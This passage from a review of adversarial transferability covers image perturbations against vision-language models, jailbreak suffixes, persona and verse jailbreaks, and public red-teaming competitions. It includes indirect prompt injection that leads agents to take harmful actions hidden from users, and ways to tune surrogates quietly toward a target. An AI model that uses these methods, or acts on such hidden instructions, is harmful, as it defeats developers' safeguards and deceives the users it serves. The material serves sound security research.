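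Those transfer rates come from toy networks, and it is less clear how much interference matters in realistic ones. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on other classes in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The correlation was 0.89 when the last layer before the output had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. They argue that ordinary training can compress features even in a wide layer. Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.79 under strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and 0.14 under weak weight decay. They claim only that interference is sufficient to cause vulnerability. It probably matters most in networks that compress their features heavily.

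Ilyas and colleagues treat adversarial fragility as a property of patterns in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each network stores it. Both groups expect similar data to produce shared weaknesses, so we can't tell which theory is right from high transfer between models trained on similar data.

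### Why transfer can be stronger in one direction

Attacks may transfer well from one model to another but poorly the other way. The size of the target's gradient can explain this difference, but the cosine between the two gradients can't, because it is the same in both directions. In the two-pixel example, an attack built on the model with gradient (3, 4) raised the other model's loss by 0.6. An attack in the other direction raises the first model's loss by 0.1 × 5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

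Robust training can make the difference much larger. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 with its usual CLIP encoder and with FARE, a version of CLIP trained further to resist perturbations. They attacked only the encoders, with a budget of 8/255, and scored LLaVA's captions against human-written ones, with higher scores being better.

| Encoder used to build the attack | Caption score with CLIP | Caption score with FARE |
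|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 115.5 | 102.4 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 |

The attack built on CLIP ruined the captions of LLaVA with CLIP but hardly affected LLaVA with FARE. The attack built on FARE worked on both, and did proportionally more damage to the CLIP version. It also transferred better to models with other encoders. At a budget of 16/255, it cut MiniGPT-4's score from 96.7 to 8.9, while the attack built on CLIP cut it to 55.2. The effect was weaker on Qwen-VL, whose score fell from 138.5 to 101.4 under the attack built on FARE and to 131.2 under the one built on CLIP.

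Mei and colleagues found that the attack built on FARE greatly changed CLIP's internal vectors, while the attack built on CLIP barely changed FARE's. This is probably because an attack on CLIP can succeed by changing fragile patterns that FARE hardly responds to, but an attack on FARE has to change patterns that both encoders use. Springer and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in classifiers. Attacks built on standard networks failed against adversarially trained ones, and success rose as the surrogate became more robust. A developer who publishes a robust encoder may therefore give attackers a better surrogate.

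## When do text attacks transfer?

Text gives an attacker some advantages that images don't. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* points out that every language model works with the same words, whereas most vision-language models pass images through a projector specific to the model. Two models also learn much the same meaning for a sentence even when their tokenizers split it differently.

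Text also leaves less room for changes that work on only one model, because the smallest possible change is a whole token. An attacker who writes 20 tokens makes 20 choices, while one who alters a small image within a budget of 16/255 can set each of some 150,000 colour values to one of up to 33 levels. With that many small adjustments, an optimiser can exploit details of the surrogate that no other model shares. A reader will notice almost any changed token, but this matters little for most jailbreaks because the attacker writes the whole prompt.

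### Strings optimised on open models

The best-known text attack comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It adds a suffix, a string of mostly meaningless tokens, to a harmful request. The attack looks for the suffix s that minimises

Σₘ Σⱼ −log pₘ(yⱼ | xⱼ, s)

Here xⱼ is a harmful request, yⱼ is the opening of an answer that complies with it, and pₘ is the probability that surrogate m assigns to that opening. The search replaces one token at a time, guided by gradients.

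Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on 25 requests using two sizes of the open model Vicuna. For one suffix, they also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then tested the suffixes on closed models with 388 other requests.

| Suffix added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
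| One built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, the attacker gets four tries at each request. The PaLM 2 figures also rest on more lenient scoring than the others, because the researchers checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied.

Success on the closed models rose during the first half of a 500-step optimisation run and then fell, which suggests that the suffix was becoming too specific to its surrogates.

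Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was vulnerable because Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers had made Vicuna a partial copy of the target. They proposed testing this by training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks built on those copies transferred better.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the same method on 13 open models and found far less transfer. They used more varied requests and judged responses with a model instead of searching for stock refusals. They also measured the gain over each model's success rate without the suffix. Suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco sometimes worked on other open models, but the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B.

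The developers of those three models had used preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to jailbreak. But preference training doesn't explain every result. OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted the suffixes without it. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment, GPT-3.5 was still vulnerable despite having received preference training, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Vicuna's link to ChatGPT would explain the difference between GPT-3.5 and the resistant open models.

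Some of the attacks were weak even on the models they were optimised on. Suffixes optimised directly on Llama-2-13B raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Two of the three suffixes optimised jointly on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 worked on neither model. Poor transfer from these surrogates may therefore be partly due to the weakness of the attacks themselves.

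### What a successful suffix changes inside a model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal changes that accompany success. They optimised 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. For each model they also calculated a refusal direction v, which is the average internal vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Earlier work had found that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. The push of a suffix is how far it moves a request away from refusal:

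push = a · v − a′ · v

where a is the model's internal vector for the request alone and a′ is its vector for the request with the suffix.

Suffixes that pushed a model's activations further away from the refusal direction transferred better, and requests that activated that direction weakly were easier to jailbreak. Movement in other directions mattered less and varied between models. The similarity in meaning between a new request and the one a suffix was built for explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model.

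Most of this analysis concerned transfer between requests on the same model. When Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models, suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5, the easier model to jailbreak, than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. A suffix can only transfer if it also pushes the target model away from refusal, and optimising it on the surrogate doesn't guarantee this.

Safety training can't be the only obstacle to transfer, because suffixes can transfer poorly even when refusal plays no part. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a harmless suffix made Gemma-2-2B answer in German on 90% of 20 prompts. The same suffix worked on 65% of them with an older Gemma model of the same size, but on only 5% with the larger Gemma-2-9B. A suffix built on Qwen3-1.7B had a 95% success rate on both that model and the similarly sized Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 60%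 on Qwen3-4B. With 20 prompts, a single prompt changes the success rate by 5 percentage points, but the drop on Gemma-2-9B is too large to be chance.

### Attack strength and model similarity

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), the final version of their 2025 paper, Angell, Brinkmann and He tested two possible predictors of transfer: how strong an attack is on the surrogate and how similar the two models are. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, about two million replies in all. The repetition mattered because, for nearly one prompt in five, the judge's scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum across the ten replies.

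To measure similarity, the researchers gave the models 10,000 harmless instructions. They took each model's internal vector at the end of the instruction, four fifths of the way through its layers, and found the 100 other instructions with the nearest vectors. If N_A(i) is the set of k nearest neighbours of instruction i in model A, the similarity of models A and B is

similarity(A, B) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

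with n = 10,000 and k = 100. If the two models agree on an average of 30 neighbours out of 100, their similarity is 0.3. Two models that arranged the instructions at random would score about 0.01. The measure compares lists of neighbours instead of the vectors themselves, so it works even when the models' vectors have different lengths.

Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well a prompt's strength on the surrogate predicted its success on the target. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the surrogate than one that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They calculated it in both directions for each pair of models and averaged the results. A high score means that an attacker can use the surrogate to pick out the prompts most likely to work on the target, but the score can be high even if the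 target resists nearly every prompt.

Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, no highly similar pair had a low score. But some dissimilar pairs had high scores, so models don't have to be very similar for strong jailbreaks to transfer.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models were that large, which leaves 15 distinct pairs. Three of the six were 70-billion-parameter Llama models, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of belonging to the same family.

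### Making a surrogate more like its target

Similar models usually have similar training data and developers, so the correlation can't show that similarity itself causes transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity deliberately. They trained three surrogates on the answers that models from other families gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the surrogates' safety training, they added 5,120 of the surrogates' own refusals. They sent the target only harmless requests during this process, as an attacker who wanted to avoid attention might.

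Training Qwen-2.5-14B on answers from Gemma-2-27B produced the largest change, raising the pair's similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. The other two pairs, Qwen-2.5-7B trained on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, gained between 0.10 and 0.12. These are large gains, since few pairs in the main experiment scored above 0.5. Training a Llama model on answers from a larger Llama had almost no effect on their similarity.

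The researchers then selected the existing jailbreaks that were strong on each surrogate and measured how often they succeeded on the target. This rate rose for all three pairs, whether the cutoff for a strong jailbreak was an average score of 0.5 or 0.9. Neither the target nor the prompts had changed, so the rate rose because scores on the surrogate now better predicted which prompts would work on the target.

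In a second test, they optimised new suffixes on each surrogate before and after its training. The suffixes optimised after training transferred better at every threshold. This test is close to the one Zou and colleagues had proposed, and its result supports their explanation of why attacks optimised on Vicuna transferred to GPT-3.5.

But the experiment covers only three pairs, with one round of training each. Training on another model's answers can also change a surrogate's style and habits in ways the similarity measure doesn't capture. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues attribute this difference to measuring similarity at a single layer. An earlier version of the paper described the increase in transfer as causal, but the final abstract calls it systematic, which fits the evidence better. All 20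 models took only text, although other researchers have tried text suffixes on vision-language models.

### Attacks that work through meaning

Many jailbreaks use readable prompts instead of optimised strings, such as asking the model to play a character or giving it an apparently good reason to comply. Angell and colleagues found that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher. They argue that natural-language jailbreaks rely on representations the models share, while ciphers rely on the quirks of particular models. Ciphers may also transfer less often because some models can't decode them.

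Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, gave 25 open and closed models harmful requests written as verse. Poems written by hand succeeded 62% of the time on average, and requests that a model had converted into verse succeeded about 43% of the time. Both rates were well above those for the same kinds of request in prose. The success rate exceeded 90% on some companies' models. These rates don't measure transfer from a particular surrogate, but they show that one way of phrasing a request can get past many companies' safety training.

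Optimised strings can contain meaningful prompts. Zou and colleagues noticed that some of their suffixes included readable instructions to begin the answer by agreeing. They observed informally that this happened more often when they optimised on several requests and several models at once. An instruction that any model can understand is one of the few things that will work on all of them. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, compared how well different attacks transfer. The attack with the highest average transfer rate, about 43%, similarly exploits language models' tendency to continue an answer that begins with agreement.

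### Evidence from public competitions

Two large competitions run by the security company Gray Swan AI measured how attacks written by people transfer between companies' models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, in which nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. When the organisers later tried successful attacks on other models, those that had worked against the more robust models transferred best. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses.

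One reusable attack template worked on several model families, but its success rate varied by family. It got three of Google's Gemini models to break the rules in 58%, 50% and 45% of the test scenarios, compared with 33% each for Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. More capable models weren't consistently harder to attack.

The second competition covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

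The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Success depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus. Attackers who can practise only on weakly defended open models are therefore at a disadvantage. Robust and standard image encoders show the same asymmetry.

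Many attacks that had beaten a model failed when the organisers repeated them on that same model, so these transfer rates should be compared with the success rate of the repeats, which was well below 100%. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, and Dziemian and colleagues note that this may have inflated transfer. An attack that beat Opus may already have been revised many times on weaker models.

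Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, so nobody had tuned an attack on it there, which makes it a cleaner test of transfer. The collected attacks succeeded on it 16% of the time, compared with 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A few templates worked across many scenarios and models. One, which presented the situation to the agent as a simulation, appeared with small changes in 63 successful attacks, covering 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. A single participant wrote all 63. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that such templates exploit something common to how developers train models to follow instructions.

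### Instructions written inside an image

An attacker can also put readable words in an image. This requires only a target model that can read text in images, not gradients or a surrogate encoder, so it resembles a text attack more than an invisible perturbation. The model may still treat words in an image differently from typed words, for example if its safety training consisted mostly of typed requests.

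*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) isolates this effect by giving four vision-language models each instruction both as ordinary text and as an image of black letters on a white background. It defines the modality gap as the success rate with images minus the success rate with text. If an instruction works 20% of the time as an image and 30% as text, the gap is −10 percentage points, meaning the attack works better as text.

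The second Gray Swan competition included eight scenarios in which agents operated a computer by looking at screenshots, with hostile instructions in places such as adverts and sidebars. Attacks succeeded in 3.1% of attempts in these scenarios, compared with 4.8% where agents received text from software tools and 2.5% in coding scenarios. Some models, however, were more vulnerable to screenshots than to text from tools. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts with screenshots and 8.9% with text from tools, and the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 1.1% and 0.6%. The tasks also differed, so the screenshots alone may not explain these gaps.

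## How do image attacks built on open models reach closed systems?

An attacker who wants to fool a closed model with an invisible perturbation has to develop it on open models, called surrogates. They alter a picture until several open vision encoders give it nearly the same vector as a different picture, and hope the closed model's encoder will also confuse the two. Attackers who write readable instructions in an image don't need surrogates.

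### The surrogate objective

Most of these attacks solve some version of one problem, which *Beyond Random Starts* writes as

δ* = argmax (1/M) · Σᵢ sim(Eᵢ(xₛ + δ), Eᵢ(xₜ)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here xₛ is the original picture, xₜ is the intended image, whose content the attacker wants the closed model to report, and δ is the perturbation. E₁ to E_M are the surrogate encoders, and sim measures the similarity of two vectors, usually as the cosine of the angle between them. The solution is the δ that gives the highest average similarity without changing any colour value by more than the budget ε.

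The formula has no term for the closed model or the user's question, so one picture can work on many models and prompts. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one altered picture led six commercial models to report a market scene, whether they were asked to describe the picture or to answer questions.

Averaging similarity over several encoders favours perturbations that work on all of them. Suppose one perturbation reaches a similarity of 0.9 on one surrogate and 0.1 on another, while a second reaches 0.6 on both. The second has the higher average, 0.6 compared with 0.5, and is more likely to depend on features that a third encoder also uses. But a perturbation with similarities of 1.0 and 0.3 would average 0.65, so an uneven result can still score highest. Nie and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows with the variance between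 surrogates.

### Matching whole images

Zhao and colleagues compared their method of matching a generated picture with a more direct one, which matches the vector of the intended text itself. With f as the surrogate's image encoder, g as its text encoder, h as the generator and c as the text, the two objectives are

text matching: maximise f(x_adv) · g(c)

image matching: maximise f(x_adv) · f(h(c))

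Text matching looked far better on the surrogate. For one version of CLIP, it raised the similarity between picture and text from 0.142 for the clean picture to 0.570, while image matching raised it only to 0.302. The generated pictures, which did show the described scenes, scored 0.313. Resemblance to the scene therefore can't explain a score of 0.570, so the optimisation must have exploited something peculiar to CLIP.

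The order was reversed on other models. Zhao and colleagues scored the models' replies against the intended text (higher scores are closer).

| Target model | Clean picture | Text matching | Image matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

They attributed the weaker transfer of text matching to overfitting, meaning the optimisation had kept raising the surrogate's score through changes that don't raise other models' scores.

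Image matching did not always transfer either, since LLaVA's replies hardly changed. *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a language model as judge. Image matching produced the intended content 90.0% of the time on UniDiffuser. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, image matching succeeded only 2.6% of the time and text matching only 3.0%.

In 2023, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues ran the first well-known test on a closed system, attacking Google's chatbot Bard. They used several surrogates and looked for perturbations in flat regions of the loss, where small differences between models should matter less. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives their success rate on image descriptions as 22%. Bard also rejected 5% of the images, according to Li and colleagues.

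### Why the closest match transferred worst

Li and colleagues looked at the failures of three earlier attacks, including those of Zhao and Dong. The perturbations were spread almost evenly over the picture and contained no clear shapes, and the attacks often produced vague replies. Li and colleagues concluded that the perturbations lacked semantic detail, meaning recognisable pieces of the intended image.

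M-Attack compares random crops of the perturbed image with the target image instead of always comparing the whole image, so each sizeable region has to resemble the target on its own. Faint fragments of the target build up in the perturbation, particularly near the centre, where the crops overlap most.

M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 at a lenient threshold, and 78% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (37%) was almost as resistant as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29%).

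The most informative comparison is between cropping the perturbed picture, the intended image, both or neither. With no cropping, the perturbed picture as a whole came closest to the intended image in the surrogates' vectors but had the lowest success rate on closed models. Transfer therefore depends on more than how well the attacker solves the surrogate problem. Some of the extra similarity must have come from changes that raise the surrogates' scores but have little effect on other models, as in Zhao and colleagues' text matching.

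Cropping only the intended image also failed most of the time, whereas cropping only the perturbed picture worked nearly as well as cropping both. So the benefit seems to come mainly from requiring the same altered pixels to work at many positions and sizes, rather than from using close-ups of the intended image. A pattern tuned to one exact division into patches can stop working when a crop shifts it. A closed model resizes and divides the picture in its own way, so a pattern that survives cropping is more likely to work there too. Rotating or shifting the picture during optimisation, which also moves the pixels relative to the patches, gave decent results in the same study.

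Overfitting may not be the whole explanation, because cropping also concentrates the changes near the centre, where a photograph's main subject often is. Li and colleagues think this concentration also helps, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

### What later attacks added

Newer attacks keep the objective and change what they compare. Jia and colleagues replace the similarity with a general distance D and minimise its sum over the surrogates:

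minimise Σₘ Dₘ(fₘ(x_adv), fₘ(xₜ)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Jia and colleagues measure the distance between two pictures in two parts, one global and one local. The global part compares the vectors for the whole pictures, as before. The local part groups an encoder's vectors for individual patches into a few clusters, each standing for a visual pattern, and pairs the clusters of one picture with those of the other so that the total mismatch is small. This is an optimal transport problem. A strict version has to pair every cluster, even one with no real counterpart, such as a patch of background. They relax this requirement for poorly matched clusters, because a forced pairing may rest on a resemblance that exists only in the surrogate's vectors.

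They also vary the brightness and colour balance of the perturbed picture during optimisation. This penalises perturbations that work only at one exact brightness, so the final perturbation is less likely to rely on details of how a single encoder handles colour.

The five surrogates were three versions of CLIP, a small open vision-language model from the InternVL3 family, and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. The perturbation budget was 16/255. Jia and colleagues also ran several earlier attacks with the same surrogates and the same 1,000 image pairs, which makes the effect of the method easier to see. FOA-Attack is an earlier version of their own attack, and M-Attack-v2 is a successor to M-Attack.

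| Attack | What it adds | Average success on six closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | Combines the vectors of whole images and captions | 0.1% |
| M-Attack | Random crops | 34.8% |
| FOA-Attack | Strict pairing of patch clusters | 39.7% |
| M-Attack-v2 | Several crops at once and extra reference images | 53.7% |
| MPCAttack | Joint use of encoders trained in different ways | 58.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | Relaxed pairing and changes of brightness and colour | 75.0% |

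The rates for the last attack ranged from 67.2% on GPT-5.4 to 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8, so Claude models no longer stand out as the hardest to attack.

Jia and colleagues removed parts of their attack one at a time and tested each reduced version on 100 pairs, where the full attack averaged 85.5%. Removing the changes of brightness and colour lowered the average by 18.0 percentage points, and removing local matching lowered it by 16.3. Giving all surrogates equal weight, instead of adjusting the weights during the attack, lowered it by 5.5 points, and strict pairing lowered it by 4.3. The two large drops are well beyond what chance would produce, but the two smaller ones are less certain.

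Removing the variation in brightness and colour cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 50% on GPT-5.4, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Jia and colleagues added colour changes to an attack that already matched local detail, whereas Li and colleagues, who found that random colour changes did much worse than cropping, used them in place of cropping. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Colour changes can make a perturbation less dependent on one encoder's colour processing, but they don't move any pixels, so they can't replace cropping.

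Jia and colleagues also prove that, if one assumption holds, a small step guided by well-paired clusters moves the target model further towards the intended image than a step that treats all pairings equally. They assume that improving a correct pairing on the surrogate also helps on the target, and that improving a wrong one doesn't. This is the gradient alignment from Demontis and colleagues' formula, applied to one part of a picture at a time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the proof can't show that any particular closed model meets the assumption.

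Nie and colleagues traced some of the overfitting to the surrogate's last layer. Most attacks match the encoder's final output, because that is where CLIP's training aligned images with text. Nie and colleagues compared the last five layers of two CLIP encoders with those of the encoders in LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same 1,000 images. The final layers of surrogate and target were not always the most similar. For the larger CLIP and InternVL-3.5, for instance, some earlier pairs were more alike.

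O-Attack therefore matches the intended image and its captions at several late layers. With three CLIP encoders as surrogates, it averaged 77.1% on ten closed models, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack. O-Attack also randomly switches off parts of the surrogates and applies the variance penalty, so the choice of layers doesn't account for the whole gain. The measured similarities come from two open models, which may not resemble the closed ones.

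O-Attack's average can't be ranked against the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues report, because the two teams used different tests. Both teams ran M-Attack on GPT-5.4. It succeeded 29.1% of the time in Nie and colleagues' test but 21.9% in Jia and colleagues' test, even though Jia and colleagues ran it with more surrogates. The two new attacks improved on M-Attack by similar amounts on GPT-5.4, 48 and 45 percentage points.

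Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, argue that the surrogate-specific part of the gradient lies mostly in fine-grained variation from pixel to pixel, while the smoother part is common to many models. They therefore filter the gradient to weaken the fine variation before each step. The evidence for this filter is mixed. Removing it lowered the attack's success rate from 44.5% to 39.0% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 72.7% on Claude Opus 4.6, but raised the rate from 50.8% to 53.1% on Gemini 3 Flash.

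### How much do more surrogates help?

All the attacks that do well on recent closed models use several surrogates, and their results get much worse with only one. When Yuan and colleagues used one CLIP encoder instead of three, their attack's success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini, and M-Attack's fell to 2% or less on all three. They kept one of the smaller encoders, so some of the drop may come from that encoder's quality rather than from using only one.

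Liu and colleagues measured the effect over a much wider range. They drew groups of 1 to 64 surrogates from a pool of 64 image classifiers, built targeted attacks on each group, and tested them on seven other classifiers. The success rate followed

success rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, α is the slope and C is the rate with one surrogate. The logarithm means that every doubling adds the same amount. If one surrogate gives 20% and each doubling adds 10 points, two surrogates give 30%, four give 40% and 64 give 80%. The last 32 surrogates then add no more than the second one did.

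The formula fit the results fairly closely. Its mean squared error ranged from 0.0023 to 0.0040 depending on the attack's target object, which corresponds to typical errors of 5 to 6 percentage points. With few surrogates, the results varied greatly depending on which ones were used, so the formula describes an average over many groups and does not reliably predict the result for a particular small group.

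The formula also has to break down eventually, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. In the example, it would give 110% for 512 surrogates. Liu and colleagues saw the rate level off when the attack was easy, so they used a very small budget in their untargeted tests to avoid this. Yuan and colleagues' results on Claude Opus 4.6 show the same limit. Going from one encoder to three raised success by about 54 points, and the formula would predict another 54 for going from three to nine, which would take the rate well past 100%.

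Liu and colleagues prove that if surrogates are independent random draws from a population of models, the best attack on T of them approaches the best attack on the whole population as T grows, and the remaining gap in loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T. But the classifiers they used as surrogates had all been trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, so they weren't independent. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a reason to expect that adding surrogates will help, and the logarithmic law as an empirical finding. A closed vision-language model may also lie outside the population that the surrogates represent. When they tried the classifier-based attacks on three open vision-language models, more surrogates still helped, but the attacks succeeded less often than on classifiers and the slope differed widely between models.

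The law also held only for optimisation methods that stop the surrogates' gradients from cancelling out.

For closed models, Liu and colleagues used 12 CLIP encoders and asked whether the model's description mentioned the intended object.

| Intended object | Budget | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8/255 | 58% | 56% | 40% |
| Cat | 16/255 | 99% | 91% | 92% |
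| Car | 8/255 | 22% | 18% | 16% |
| Car | 16/255 | 52% | 42% | 50% |

The choice of object made almost as much difference as doubling the budget. Getting a model to mention a cat is easier than getting it to describe a whole scene, so these rates aren't comparable with M-Attack's 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they show that the model didn't resist every transferred image as well as it resisted M-Attack.

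With more surrogates, the perturbations also looked more like the intended object. Zhao and colleagues, who built their perturbations by matching whole images, had found no recognisable content in them. This fits Li and colleagues' diagnosis. A pattern that dozens of encoders all represent as a cat probably contains some of a cat's visible features.

A large perturbation budget also makes it harder to distinguish an adversarial perturbation from a faint picture. Liu and colleagues point out that as the budget grows to 16/255 and beyond, the original photograph matters less and less and the attack becomes a way of generating images. Some attacks at that budget may therefore transfer because closed models correctly detect faint content that people overlook, not because the models share an error. The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described would then explain less of the attacks'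 success on closed models than of their success on classifiers attacked with tiny budgets.

### Do reasoning models resist?

Li et al. and Yuan et al. each tested their own attack on models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer and on models that don't. This reasoning might help a model detect that a picture makes no sense.

| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Source |
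|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 35% | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 81% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 46.1% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 74.0% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 51.0% | Yuan and colleagues |

None of the differences exceeds 3 points, and they go in both directions. M-Attack also succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, about the same as on GPT-4o.

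Li and colleagues suggest this happens because reasoning takes place only in text, while the paired models share similar vision components. Yuan and colleagues give a similar explanation. The attack corrupts the visual evidence before reasoning starts, and further reasoning can't restore it. Nie and colleagues found that raising a model's reasoning effort gave no reliable protection and could even strengthen the attack.

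These explanations are plausible, but none of these studies compared the models' internal vectors to confirm them. The tests in the table also asked only for descriptions, which require little checking of what the picture shows. A task in which the picture contradicts other information would better test whether reasoning can help.

### Results on the newest models

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested their attack on five newer models. It succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, and 75.6% of the time on Claude Opus 5. MPCAttack, the better of the two rival attacks they included, averaged 45.2% across the five models.

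*Beyond Random Starts*, from November 2026, tests three later models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Its method, SPARK, trains a network on about 50,000 pairs of images to predict a useful perturbation directly from the original image and the target image. An existing attack can then start from this prediction instead of random noise. On these models, this raised the success rate of the strongest version of Wang and colleagues' attack by 4.4 percentage points.

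SPARK alone, with no optimisation for the individual picture, succeeded 54.9% of the time on six open target models. Wang and colleagues' attack, which optimises every picture separately, reached 61.6% with the same three surrogates. Starting from SPARK's predictions helped by a similar amount whether or not its training had included the kind of object pictured. Much of what makes a perturbation transfer must therefore follow regular patterns that a network can learn from other pictures.

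## How much depends on the vision encoder and the rest of the image pipeline?

An attacker who builds a perturbation on open vision encoders can't check how it will affect the target's encoder, or the projector and language model that follow. To transfer, the attack must meet both of Zhang and colleagues' conditions: the perturbation must change the output of the target's encoder, and that change must reach the answer. If, for example, a perturbation substantially changes the encoder's output for 60% of images, and half of those changes reach the answer, the attack succeeds on 30% of images.

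Sharing an encoder should satisfy the first condition, but it doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP ViT-L/14, the surrogate in Zhang and colleagues' main tests. Their attack, GDA, spoiled 99.8% of OpenFlamingo's captions but only 55.4% of LLaVA's.

OpenFlamingo seems easy to mislead regardless of which surrogate model the attack uses. It misclassified 54% of unaltered pictures in a ten-category test, compared with 7% for LLaVA. An end-to-end attack built on BLIP-2, which has a different encoder, spoiled 59% of OpenFlamingo's captions but only 23% to 28% of those from four other open models. The encoders may also explain part of the gap between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, because LLaVA-1.5 normally uses a version of CLIP ViT-L/14 that OpenAI trained further on 336-pixel images, while OpenFlamingo uses the 224-pixel original.

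### Models rely on different parts of a picture

Zhang and colleagues suggest that perturbations often fail to transfer because they change parts of an image that matter to the surrogate but not to the target. To test this, they mapped how important each patch of an image was to different models. To compare two maps, they took the top 20% of patches in each and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one.

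The overlap was 0.16 between SigLIP and the larger of two CLIP encoders, and 0.10 between SigLIP and the smaller one. Both figures are very low, since two random choices of 20% of the patches would have an overlap of about 0.11 (on average they would share 4% of all patches and cover 36% between them). LLaVA's overlap with CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder it contains, was also 0.11. The patches the encoder attends to most are therefore not necessarily the ones LLaVA uses to generate text. But attention maps are an imperfect guide to what a model uses, so some of the disagreement may come from the method.

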